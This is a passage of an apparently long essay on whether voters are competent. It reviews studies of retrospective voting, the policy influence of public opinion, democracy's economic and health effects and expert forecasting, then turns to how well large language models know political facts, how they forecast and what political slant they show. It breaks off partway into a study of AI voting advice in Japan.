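Voters who misread a table about gun control may still be able to tell whether their own lives have improved. Retrospective voting means rewarding or punishing those in office for how things have gone, which requires much less of people than judging policies does. The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1966 that voters could control politicians in this way, as "rational gods of vengeance and of reward". A steelworker does not need to know whether a tariff, a tax cut or a training scheme would best protect her job. If she votes against any government under which steel jobs disappear, politicians who want to stay in office have a reason to find out which policy works best.

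If Key was right, much of voters' ignorance is tolerable. But his account fails if people blame officials for things they did not cause, because good officials then lose office through bad luck. It also fails if people remember only the last few months. Suppose the economy grows 4 percent a year for three years under one government, then not at all in election year. When its rival was in office, the economy grew only in election year, by 4 percent. Total growth was about 12 percent under the first government, but voters who look only at election year will prefer the rival.

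### Sharks and Woodrow Wilson

In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey. Tourists stayed away, and hotels along much of the shore were about three quarters empty in the second week of July. President Woodrow Wilson, a former governor of the state, was running for re-election that November.

*Blind Retrospection*, a paper Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels first presented in 2002, made famous the argument that governments regularly lose votes over natural misfortunes they did not cause, such as droughts, floods and shark attacks. Using Woodrow Wilson's 1912 results as a baseline, they estimated that the 1916 shark attacks lost him about 3 percentage points in the four counties of the Jersey Shore. In Ocean County, they found that his vote fell by about 10 points or more in the beach towns compared with towns slightly inland. Somin and others have since cited such findings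 as evidence against democracy.

Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, looked for the same effect elsewhere. They compared county results in presidential elections with every recorded fatal shark attack in the United States from 1872 to 2012, 97 in all. The president's party did an estimated 0.5 points worse in a county where an attack happened, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fowler and Hall tried ten versions of the test, and none gave an effect larger than one point in either direction.

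They then reran the New Jersey analysis with different choices. Achen and Bartels had allowed for counties with strong party machines, local organizations that traded jobs and favours for votes, and had left out Essex County, whose Democratic machine had fought Wilson in 1912.

| Version of the county analysis | Wilson's estimated loss (points) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.2 | Yes |
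| Essex County included | 3.4 | Yes |
| Only the two counties with attacks count as affected | 2.8 | No |
| All coastal counties count as affected | 2.1 | No |
| No allowance for party machines | 2.3 | No |
| Machine counties from a list for the 1960s | 2.1 | No |

Combining these and similar choices produced 396 versions. The estimated loss was smaller than the original in 91 percent of them and not statistically significant in 74 percent. The town result was more fragile. Adding one omitted town, Seaside Park, cut the estimated loss in Ocean County from 12.8 points to 5.6. When Fowler and Hall included the beach towns of all four counties, the loss disappeared.

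Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that many of these versions got the history wrong. Immigrant voters had turned against Wilson since 1912, partly because he leaned towards Britain in the First World War. An analysis that ignores the machine counties' special position therefore compares the shore with places where Wilson lost votes for another reason. When Achen and Bartels allowed for immigration or city life in other ways, the estimated loss stayed at about 3 points.

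Achen and Bartels also defended leaving out Seaside Park. Before 1913, people in the neighbouring settlement of Seaside Heights would have needed two trains to reach their official polling place, 11 miles away. Achen and Bartels argue that these people voted in Seaside Park instead, so the town's 1912 and 1916 totals cover different voters. Their evidence is good, but it supports only the result for Ocean County.

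A different test by Fowler and Hall is harder to answer. They compared coastal and inland counties in 593 state elections that followed no fatal shark attack. A reliable method would have found a statistically significant difference in about 5 percent of these elections, but this one found a difference in 27 percent. Votes in neighbouring counties tend to shift together for local reasons, so four shore counties provide much less evidence than four unrelated ones would. Achen and Bartels answered that nobody had identified another cause for the shift in 1916, but the test does not require one, because it shows that similar shifts are common without shark attacks.

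The statistician Andrew Gelman reached a similar view in *Just when you thought it was safe to go back into the water* (2019). He wrote that the data are consistent with either a real effect or none, and that people who make a surprising claim have to support it. Researchers are still debating the case, most recently in *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026), an article on tourism and the 1916 vote.

Both sides now agree that a typical shark attack does not affect presidential elections. Achen and Bartels say they never claimed otherwise, because the 1916 attacks were unusual: they did serious economic damage, and people explicitly blamed Wilson. They add that the important question is how many elections irrelevant events influence, even if few such events have any effect. That distinction is fair, but it means the shark attacks alone are not enough to support the argument. Their study of droughts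 and wet spells across the twentieth century covers far more voters, and they found that voters punished the president's party for both "most of the time".

### Why a fair voter might punish bad luck

Even a proven link between disasters and votes would not show that voters are irrational. An event outside an official's control can give voters a chance to learn about that official, as Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg point out in *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2018).

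Suppose the voters in each of 100 towns think their mayor is 60 percent likely to be competent and a challenger 50 percent likely. In a quiet year they learn nothing new, so they re-elect all 100 mayors. If a flood instead hits every town, the mayors' responses reveal which of them are competent. If the voters' estimate was right, 40 mayors turn out to be incompetent and lose. The floods have cut the re-election rate from 100 to 60 percent, even though the mayors didn't cause them and the voters made no mistake.

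Floods and election results alone can't show that voters blame mayors for the weather, because voters may be judging how mayors prepared for the floods or responded to them. To show that voters are irrational, researchers need an event that reveals nothing about the people in office and requires no response from them.

### College football

Football results seemed to meet that requirement. *Irrelevant events affect voters' evaluations of government performance* (Healy, Malhotra and Mo, 2010) argued that a win by the local college team puts people in a good mood, which makes them kinder to whoever is in power. A working-paper version, *Do Irrelevant Events Affect Voters’ Decisions?*, tested this with 62 major teams and elections for president, senator and governor from 1964 to 2006. A win in the ten days before an election raised the incumbent party's vote in the team's home county by 1.6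 percentage points.

Healy and colleagues used betting odds to separate surprising results from expected ones, because good teams might happen to play in places that like incumbents. The results of games played after the election were unrelated to the vote, as one would expect if the method was sound. The researchers also surveyed people during a 2009 basketball tournament and found that unexpected wins raised approval of President Barack Obama. Making people aware of the reasons for their mood weakened the effect.

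Pablo Montagnes and Anthony Fowler, who later questioned the shark result too, suspected that the football result was a fluke. In *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, they tested predictions that should hold if the effect was real. It should be stronger where people care more about college football, in the team's home county, and when the incumbent is running again. Professional football should have a similar effect. None of these predictions held up. But Healy and colleagues had found a larger effect for teams with high attendance or a national title, so whether the effect is stronger where fans are more enthusiastic depends partly on how researchers measure enthusiasm.

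Two of the original researchers, Malhotra and Mo, then joined Matthew Graham and Gregory Huber to repeat the football study with more elections and a plan registered in advance. In *Irrelevant Events and Voting Behavior*, they also repeated a study of tornadoes and Achen and Bartels's work on droughts and floods. They reported that each study "replicates well in some areas and poorly in others". The football estimates became weaker, but most were still in the same direction.

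Fowler and Montagnes objected that the expanded data still consisted mostly of the old data. Suppose an original study of 1,000 cases found an effect of 1.6 points purely by luck, and 400 new cases show no effect at all. The combined estimate is

(1,000 × 1.6 + 400 × 0)/1,400 ≈ 1.1 points,

which looks like support even though the new evidence contains none. When they looked only at elections after 2006, most estimates pointed the wrong way.

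Graham and colleagues replied in *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?* that Fowler and Montagnes had misclassified some years and given too much weight to secondary tests. The original analyses that used betting odds began in 1985, so Graham and colleagues counted the elections of 1980 to 1984 as new data. They say the new data strengthen the finding when those elections are included. Fowler and Montagnes answered that the original study had already used those elections in its other analyses, and that the registered plan had called them "in-sample".

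Fowler and Montagnes have the stronger argument, because testing whether a result was a fluke requires data that could not have contributed to it. Still, there have been few elections since 2006, so a small effect remains possible. Both sides accept that 1.6 points was too high.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. Busby and Druckman (2018), in *Football and Public Opinion*, partly reproduced an experiment in which a college football game influenced approval of the president, though the experiment measured approval in a survey rather than votes. Müller and Kneafsey (2021), in *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*, studied Gaelic football and hurling in Ireland, a country of 4.9 million people where county teams sell about 1.5 million championship tickets a year. They compared match results with the results of general elections since 1922 and local elections since 1942, and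 found no effect on incumbents or governing parties. Opinions of the prime minister also did not differ between people interviewed just before and just after 135 matches.

Even if the original football estimate was right, much of the effect on a national election would cancel out, because some teams win and others lose on any given weekend. Football could still decide a close race in a state with one dominant team, but it would not favour any party or policy for long.

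### Disaster relief and preparation

A more damaging finding is that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, both of which governments do control. Healy and Malhotra (2009) found this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* by combining data on disasters, government spending and election returns. They estimated that a dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of future damage.

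On that estimate, $10 million spent on preparation would prevent $150 million of damage and win no votes. A president who waited for the disaster and then paid for relief would be more popular. Healy and Malhotra conclude that this leads governments to spend too little on preparation. Unlike the effect of football results, this error always favours relief over preparation, so it does not cancel out across counties or elections.

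Rewarding prompt relief isn't irrational, since it is a real achievement, and a family whose house floods knows who sent the cheque. Voters have no comparable way to notice prevention, because they may never learn that a new drainage system kept their house dry. The figures come from actual spending and elections, not an experiment, so some other difference between the places that received relief and those that did not may explain part of the reward.

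In *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters*, Taheri Hosseinkhani (2025) examined more than 10,000 results for candidates in American mayoral races from 1989 to 2021. A disaster in the same quarter as the election raised the incumbent mayor's vote by over 6 points, whereas blind punishment would have lowered it. Earlier disasters had no detectable effect. Taheri Hosseinkhani attributes the gain to people rallying around a visible leader, but voters may also have been rewarding good crisis management. Turnout fell by 1.4 points, so a change in who voted may also have contributed.

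### Luck and recent events in an experiment

In real elections, giving more weight to recent events can be sensible, because a president's policies may take years to work and the latest results may be a better guide to the next term. Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz published experiments in 2012 in which these reasons did not apply. Participants received a series of payments from a computerized "allocator", which stood in for a politician, and then decided whether to keep or replace it. The researchers told participants to weigh all its payments equally, which would also increase their expected earnings.

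Although the information they needed was readily available throughout, participants still gave recent payments too much weight, especially if they learned late that they would have to make a choice. They were also more likely to keep the allocator after winning an unrelated lottery. A message that drew attention to recent payments made them rely on those payments more.

These results are firmer than the shark and football findings because the experimenters knew the right answer and assigned luck at random. They suggest that a government could exploit voters by saving good news for election year or by asking people how they feel now. They do not show how large the mistakes are in an election, where parties, journalists and opponents can remind people of the whole record.

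Voters' bias towards recent events may be partly correctable. In a 2014 study, Andrew Healy and Lenz found that Americans meant to judge presidents on growth over the whole term, but used election-year growth instead because it was easier to recall. People relied less on the final year when the researchers showed them total growth for the whole term.

### Telling voters how officials performed

If voters judge badly because they don't know what officials have done, telling them should help. Thad Dunning and colleagues tested this with seven coordinated field trials, planned for Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, India, Mexico and Uganda. The teams agreed on a common design and registered a plan for their joint analysis before seeing any results, which made it hard to report only the successes. Shortly before an election, they gave randomly chosen voters non-partisan information about how politicians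 had performed.

In 2019, Dunning and colleagues published the combined results of the six trials that went ahead. Neither good nor bad news about incumbents had a noticeable overall effect on how people voted.

In a 2020 article, Trevor Incerti compared survey and field experiments on whether voters punish corruption. In the survey experiments, where people read about an imaginary candidate, corruption cut support by about 32 percentage points. In the field experiments, where people learned about real politicians before voting, the average effect was approximately zero.

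The surveys probably exaggerate how much voters punish corruption. Condemning an imaginary mayor takes no effort and makes a respondent look good, whereas voting against a real one may mean electing a party the voter dislikes. The field trials may understate how much voters punish corruption, because some people never read a leaflet, doubt its source or already know what's in it. Unlike an AI system, a leaflet also can't answer questions.

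News that reaches a whole town may have more effect. In a 2008 study of Brazil's programme of auditing randomly selected municipalities, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that corrupt mayors were less likely to win re-election if the government published their audit before the vote. The effect was stronger where local radio could spread the news. Voters there punished corruption when they heard about it publicly and could expect their neighbours to know too.

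### Weak responses and random ones

Responding weakly to relevant information is a different problem from responding to irrelevant events. Weak responses let bad officials stay in office, while responses to irrelevant events can also remove good ones. Suppose 60 percent of voters would support a mayor, and a report that she stole public money lowers that to 59 percent. Voters have barely reacted, but they have moved in the right direction, and a clearer report or a better opponent might move more of them. If her support instead falls by a point because the local team lost, better information about her record will not fix the mistake.

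The case that voters punish officials at random is therefore much weaker than its popularity suggests. The studies of shark attacks and football games provide little reliable evidence for it, and the broader findings on droughts and floods have only partly replicated. The lottery experiment shows that irrelevant luck can affect a choice, but not that it often changes who wins an election.

There is stronger evidence that voters neglect prevention and favour recent results. These faults also matter more for premise 2, because they can give every government the same bad incentive. But neither fault concerns what voters want, since someone who gives a president no credit for flood defences presumably still wants to be protected from floods.

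## From voters' errors to government decisions

Premise 3 is that voters' errors make government decisions worse. Voters rarely decide policy themselves, so their mistaken beliefs usually affect it through parties, legislatures, agencies and courts, any of which can weaken or strengthen the effect. For example, voters who give politicians no credit for flood defences do harm only if politicians respond by building too few.

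### The route from a belief to a law

In March 2002, President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel. Many Americans believed that imports destroyed jobs, and steel-making states such as Pennsylvania and West Virginia mattered to his re-election. But he imposed the tariffs without a vote, under a 1974 law in which Congress let presidents do so if a federal agency, the International Trade Commission, first found that imports had seriously harmed an industry. The administration left out imports from Canada, Mexico and many poorer countries, and exempted hundreds of products after companies that buy steel complained. The World Trade Organization then ruled against the tariffs, the European Union threatened to retaliate, and Bush lifted them in December 2003.

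Other institutions also affect whether voters' errors become policy. Party members or primary voters choose the candidates, so people who overrate tariffs can vote for a candidate who supports them only if a party nominates one. Courts can strike down a law that exceeds the government's powers. At the next election, voters judge results as well as promises. A government that passes a popular tariff may lose votes when cars become more expensive, which gives politicians a reason to ignore a popular mistake. That reason is weak if voters don't blame the tariff for the higher prices.

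The same institutions can also magnify an error. Few people vote in primaries, so a mistaken minority can choose a party's candidate. A president who needs to win a steel-producing state may give its voters more trade protection than most of the country wants.

### Wrong but heeded, or right but ignored

Caplan and Stringham (2005), in *Mises, Bastiat, Public Opinion, and Public Choice*, contrast two explanations of why democracies adopt bad policies. In the first, which dominated the economic study of politics from the 1960s to the 1980s, voters are "right, but ignored". For example, sugar farmers gain a lot from limits on imported sugar, while each shopper loses a little and never hears about it, so only the farmers lobby. In the second, which Caplan shares with much earlier economists such as Frédéric Bastiat, voters are "wrong, but heeded". On this view, politicians who defy public opinion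 lose office to others who share it, and even lobbyists have to persuade the public that a tariff will help the country.

Only the second explanation supports premise 3. If voters are right but ignored, overruling them would make matters worse, and the remedy would be to make officials more accountable.

If Caplan is right, most existing policies should be popular. Using the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, he and Edward Stringham found that they largely were. Fewer than one in ten respondents wanted to cut Social Security, and solid majorities backed current spending on roads and bridges. The exceptions included foreign aid, which most people wanted to cut, and immigration, which nearly two thirds wanted to reduce in 1994.

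Immigration is an awkward exception because it is also Caplan's favourite example of a public error. If he is right about its benefits, officials were partly protecting voters from their own mistake. He approves of this in his Cato Unbound essay, telling officials to "go for it" if they have enough leeway to push through an amnesty for immigrants.

A policy's popularity is also weak evidence that public opinion caused it. People may like a pension programme because it already pays them, and Lenz found that voters adopt the positions of politicians they already prefer. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, makes a stricter comparison between opinion and policy, covering 39 policies across the American states. States were more likely to have a policy when more of their residents supported it, but the law matched majority opinion only about half the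 time.

Some bad policies don't come from voters' mistakes. Caplan and Stringham give the example of a rent control law that saves 1,000 tenants $1 each and costs 10 landlords $200 each. Tenants who understand the law perfectly may still vote for it, although landlords lose $1,000 more than tenants gain. Premise 3 requires policies that are bad because voters misjudged them, so a list of bad policies is not enough to establish it.

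### Whose opinions predict policy

If officials often depart from majority opinion, other people may be influencing them. Gilens and Benjamin Page examined this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). According to The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarizes research for reporters, their data covered the positions of voters and interest groups on 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002. Gilens and Page estimated what middle-income and high-income people wanted, then checked whether the government made each proposed change within four years.

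Gilens and Page found that the government adopted a change about 18 percent of the time when a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about 45 percent of the time when four fifths did. Once they accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the views of average citizens made almost no difference.

Ordinary Americans still often get what they want, because they usually agree with the affluent. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the data in 2017 and found that middle-income and affluent Americans were on the same side of about 90 percent of the issues. On the 185 issues where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle-income group 47 percent. When two groups' opinions are so similar, a regression has trouble separating their influence. Bashir (2015) argued that Gilens and Page's test tends to underestimate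 the influence of average citizens.

If Gilens and Page are even partly right, average voters' errors affect policy less than Caplan supposes. But the resulting policy does not necessarily reflect better judgment. Affluent people score higher on political quizzes, yet Caplan found that income had almost no connection with economic beliefs. Affluent people also have their own interests, for example in the estate tax, and businesses that lobby for a tariff may understand exactly what it will cost everyone else.

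### Income after democratization

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) found that countries' economies grew more after they gave power to voters, which makes Premise 3 harder to believe. The study covered 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 away from it.

Democracies are richer than other countries, but that may be because of their history or geography. Countries also tend to democratize during economic slumps, so a recovery that was coming anyway could look like a benefit of democracy. The main method deals with both problems through the equation

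*y*ₜ = β*D*ₜ + γ₁*y*ₜ₋₁ + γ₂*y*ₜ₋₂ + γ₃*y*ₜ₋₃ + γ₄*y*ₜ₋₄ + country effect + year effect + error.

Here *y* is the logarithm of a country's income per person in a given year, and *D* is 1 if the country is a democracy that year and 0 otherwise. The country effect controls for lasting differences between countries, the year effect for worldwide booms and recessions, and the four earlier values of *y* for the slump.

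Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that democracy raises income by about 0.79 percent at first. Most of each year's gain carries over to the next, since the four coefficients on past income add up to 0.963. The long-run gain is therefore 0.79/(1 − 0.963), or about 21 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. Two other methods gave estimates of 20 to 25 percent. One of them used waves of democratization in neighbouring countries to isolate political changes that did not originate in a country's own economy.

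These estimates depend on the assumption that countries which democratized would otherwise have grown like countries with similar recent incomes. Acemoglu and colleagues call this assumption strong but not implausible. Using regional waves of democratization does not fully remove the problem, because other changes can accompany a wave. In eastern Europe after 1989, for instance, countries gave up central planning around the time they began holding free elections.

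Later studies of the same data have mostly found smaller or less certain effects. In *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness*, Eberhardt (2022) let the effect differ between countries and found an average gain of about 10 percent. He also found that the estimate from regional waves lost statistical significance when he dropped between 3 and 7 percent of the observations. Pesaran and Smith (2026) reproduced the original result in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, but it shrank and lost significance when they allowed countries to follow different long-term trends. In *A Simple Robust Procedure in Instrumental Variables Regression*, Jiao (2026) could not rule out an effect of zero after removing unusual observations, though he found little evidence that democracy holds growth back.

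Democracy may have an effect even when a study finds no statistically significant one. In *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, Doucette (2024) randomly matched countries' real income records with other countries' records of democracy, so any connection was due to chance. He then added an effect of known size and checked how often a standard method detected it. Even with about 180 countries and two centuries of data, the effect had to be around 16 percent for the method to detect it four times in five. With 75 countries, it had to be around 24 percent. Such studies could easily miss a gain of 10 percent, and those that do detect a small effect are likely to exaggerate it.

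Democracy therefore probably raises income somewhat, but nobody knows by how much. There is little evidence that letting ordinary people vote makes countries poorer than they would be under unelected rulers.

### Health and war

Research on health supports the same conclusion. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on Health Outcomes* (2025) is a Stanford review in the series The Case for Democracy, so its selection may favour findings favourable to democracy. Its best evidence comes from Masayuki Kudamatsu, who compared children born to the same mother before and after democratization in sub-Saharan Africa. Infant mortality fell by about 12 percent. There was no similar fall where dictators held fraudulent elections or where one leader replaced another without democratization.

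The review also includes contrary evidence from Michael Ross, who found that democracy had little or no effect on child deaths once he accounted for differences between countries and periods. He argued that earlier studies had neglected autocracies that performed well. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Another study in the review estimated that about two thirds of the fall in infant mortality comes within 30 years of political liberalization, so research on shorter periods would miss much of the fall.

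*Democracy and Armed Conflict* (Hegre 2014) concludes that two democracies are less likely than other pairs of states to fight each other. The main objection is that economic and social conditions may produce both democracy and peace.

### Good results from ignorant voters

None of this requires voters to be well informed. Democracies could do better than autocracies because their voters are wise, but also because autocrats are often terrible and even poorly informed voters restrain politicians a little. Acemoglu and colleagues' measure of democracy combines elections with checks on executive power and, to a lesser extent, civil rights, so some of the extra income may come from courts that protect property or newspapers that expose theft.

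Premise 3 can therefore be true despite these results. Suppose democracy makes a country 10 percent richer than autocracy would, but the country would be another 5 percent richer without its voters' mistakes about trade and housing. Acemoglu and colleagues found larger gains from democracy where more people had attended secondary school. This would fit with better-informed voters making fewer such mistakes, although educated workers may simply be better placed to benefit from new investment.

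Winston Churchill called democracy the worst form of government except for all the others that people had tried. Caplan replies that nobody would accept the same argument as a defence of markets that pollute the air, and that a government can limit democracy without abolishing it. He is right that the historical record can't rule out a better system. It contains no country where a council of economists or an AI system could veto laws, so it can't show whether such a country would do better.

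### The record of expert forecasters

Whether voters' errors justify giving a council a veto depends on how often the council would be wrong. Suppose a legislature that follows mistaken voters passes 100 laws, 30 of them harmful. The council strikes down 60 percent of the harmful laws and, by mistake, 20 percent of the good ones. It blocks 18 harmful laws and 14 good ones, a small improvement if all the laws matter equally. If it instead strikes down 30 percent of the good ones, it blocks 21 of them, and the country would be better off without the veto.

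Nobody has measured these rates for a real council. In related work for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected some 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible answers. For example, a country's growth could rise, fall or stay about the same.

On average, the experts scored no better than someone who gave each answer a probability of one third. This does not mean that they knew nothing. Tetlock's scoring penalized overconfidence, using the squared difference between each probability and what happened (1 for the answer that came true, 0 for the others). Someone who gives each answer one third always scores

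(1/3 − 1)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² ≈ 0.67,

where lower is better. An expert who gives one answer 80 percent and the others 10 percent each scores 0.06 when right and 1.46 when wrong. If she is right half the time, which is well above chance, she averages 0.76 and loses to the person who knows nothing.

The experts were often overconfident. Events they called impossible happened about 15 percent of the time, and roughly a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. Simple rules that projected recent trends predicted better than the experts, and statistical models did better still.

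Tetlock's other comparisons bear more directly on voters. Berkeley students who had read only a short briefing made much worse forecasts than the experts, but experts did about as well outside their own field as in it. Being a well-informed reader of the news seems to have helped a lot, and specializing in a subject added very little.

These results do not settle how well economists would use a veto. As Caplan pointed out, Tetlock left out easy questions, on which experts may have a larger advantage over the public. Judging a law can also be harder than forecasting, because it requires knowing what would happen both with and without the law, and only one of these can be observed. In later tournaments, Tetlock and his colleagues identified consistently accurate volunteers by their earlier scores rather than their credentials. Anyone who wants to replace voters' judgment with that of a council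 or an AI system should have to show that it has a similar record of accuracy on the decisions in question.

### What elections do besides choosing policy

Elections can also help prevent violence even when voters choose policies badly, and a comparison of error rates leaves this out. The economist Ludwig von Mises, whose political ideas Caplan and Stringham defend, thought the essential point of democracy was that rulers could be "peaceably changed if conflict occurs". The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in 1999 that power could change hands peacefully even if a coin toss decided who governed, because a party that expects another chance in a few years has less reason to start a civil war. Voters need no political knowledge for this to work, but the losers must accept the result.

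Removing bad governments requires only a little knowledge. Suppose voters throw out a bad government 60 percent of the time and a good one 40 percent of the time. A bad government then has about a 6 percent chance of surviving three elections, and a good one about 22 percent. These voters would lose many good governments, but they would rarely keep a bad one for long. As in Key's account of retrospective voting, they need to know only who is in power and whether something has gone badly wrong.

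Elections also reveal what different groups need, and the least educated voters may have the most to add. Thomas Fujiwara's *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015) examines this in Brazil, where people who read poorly had trouble filling in paper ballots and many of their votes did not count. In 1998, larger municipalities switched to electronic machines that showed the candidates' photographs, while smaller ones kept paper. Fujiwara compared municipalities just above and below the size cutoff and found that the machines raised valid votes by more than a tenth of turnout. As the machines spread, state governments spent more on health care. Mothers with little education made more prenatal visits and had fewer underweight babies, while better-educated mothers saw no such change.

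These new voters would probably have done badly on a civics quiz. But they knew what their lives lacked, and politicians responded once their votes counted. Voters need enough knowledge to tell which candidates will help them, but they can get it from shortcuts and ordinary experience.

Finally, elections give rulers a reason to prevent suffering that would not otherwise affect them. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine. Critics dispute a few cases, but India since independence has had nothing comparable to the famine in China between 1958 and 1961, when tens of millions starved. Voters don't need to understand farming to punish a government that lets people starve, but they do need to hear about the starvation. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found in 2002 that Indian states where more people read newspapers distributed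 more food when harvests failed.

This benefit depends more on what voters know than the others described here do, and it is weakest where harm is hard to see. Sen noted that India avoided famine while tolerating widespread chronic hunger, which rarely makes the news.

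## Applying the same tests to AI systems

Evidence about voters cannot establish premise 4, that an available AI system would decide better than they do. AI systems can have the same faults as voters, so the same tests are worth running on them. Most systems that people propose as judges are large language models (LLMs), which companies train on enormous amounts of text and then adjust to give answers that get high ratings. New versions appear every few months, so a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

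### Knowledge and forecasting

Leading models know far more political facts than voters do. They can name the three branches of government and all five First Amendment rights, and explain what the Taft-Hartley Act did. Rational ignorance does not limit them, because the company that trains a model pays for its knowledge once and can then use that knowledge for any number of decisions.

Models are less reliable on recent events because their training stops at a certain date, and after that they depend on what they can look up. For Claude Mythos 5.1, that date is June 2026, according to the system card (a report on a new model's tests) that Anthropic published in September. On factual questions it had to answer without looking anything up, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than the earlier Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its overall score was about the same.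 It is not clear that this would make it a better judge, since a wrong answer can do more harm than admitting ignorance. In Pew's 2010 survey, most people who could not identify the chief justice said they did not know.

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested how well models report what political parties stand for. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash about party positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections, and gave them passages in which the parties explained those positions. Three other models checked whether the answers were accurate, impartial and no more certain than the evidence allowed. For the German parties, the average score was 97 percent when the evidence was clear. It fell to 86 percent when the researchers removed the relevant passage, 85 percent when they made it vague, and 80 percent when they added a contradictory one.

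Real politics often resembles the harder conditions, since parties can be deliberately vague and a bill's supporters and opponents contradict each other. The models' answers also shifted with the party's name, which suggests that they filled gaps with what they had learned about the party in training. Attentive American voters in Dancey and Sheagley's study similarly wrongly assumed that a senator had voted with her party.

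Judging a policy also requires predicting what it will do. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which people and models estimate the probability of events that have not happened yet, so nobody can look up the answer. Forecasts are scored by squared error, as in Tetlock's work. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters (the consistently accurate volunteers from Tetlock's later tournaments) scored 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Leading models were already more accurate than the typical member of the public.

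The institute extrapolated that models would catch up with superforecasters around November 2026, give or take about a year. GPT-4.5 is now several generations old, so the gap may already have closed. On this evidence, a leading model would predict political and economic events better than most voters. But many of the questions resolve within months, so a good record on them is weaker evidence that a model can predict what a pension reform will do over thirty years.

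### Political slant

A political slant could give a model systematic errors of its own, and researchers have measured it in several ways.

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked ordinary Americans to judge the political slant of AI models' answers. Stanford GSB, the business school where Hall teaches, reports that they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. The 10,007 participants then made 180,126 judgments without knowing which model had written which answer, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. A short instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less slanted, especially to Republicans.

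An answer that seems slanted may still be correct, because the facts sometimes favor one party. Westwood and his coauthors doubt that this explains their result, since most of their questions were about trade-offs between values and even Democrats noticed a slant.

The developers' own tests are more reassuring. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five wordings for each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for faults such as stating political opinions as its own or covering only one side. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than earlier ones. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but this is less impressive than it sounds because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing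 to do with politics.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending Republican health policy and another for an essay defending the Democrats'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model had helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

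A company that grades its own product has a conflict of interest, though GPT-5 agreed with the grades Claude gave 92 percent of the time. The comparison was also uneven, because Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation starts, but ran Claude with its usual one, which included instructions to be even-handed.

These studies disagree mainly because they measure different things. A lawyer can write equally good briefs for both sides of a case and still have a firm view about who should win. Anthropic's test measures how well a model argues each side. Other tests make the model choose a side, and they usually find a slant. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 1,540 Pew survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model's answers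 were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63 percent of the questions, and on 75 to 82 percent of those that divided the parties most.

Small changes to a test can also change a model's measured political position. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, in 300 variations and 14 languages. Most models came out left-wing and libertarian on average, but their positions moved considerably with the language, instructions and answer format. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) avoid quizzes by comparing models' votes on parliamentary motions with the parties' actual votes.

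Tests that force a model to choose are the most relevant to a machine veto, because a veto is a choice. A political slant would also matter more in a single model that ruled on every law than in a voter, because partisans on the left and right partly offset one another in an election, but nothing would offset the model's slant.

None of these tests compared a model's answers with economists' answers to the 1996 survey that Caplan used. Even a close match would be hard to interpret, because models learn from economists' books and articles and may simply repeat what economists say, including their mistakes. A model trained on the economics of the 1990s would probably have overestimated, as economists did, how quickly workers who lost jobs to imports would find new ones. A better test would use questions about policies whose effects researchers measured only after the model's training had ended.

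### Voting advice in Japan

*AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, a post in Hall's newsletter Free Systems, describes a more specific distortion that he and his coauthor Sho Miyazaki found during Japan's snap election in early 2026. They invented 36,300 voters with different political views, genders and home regions, then asked GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and the older GPT-4o Mini which party each voter should support.

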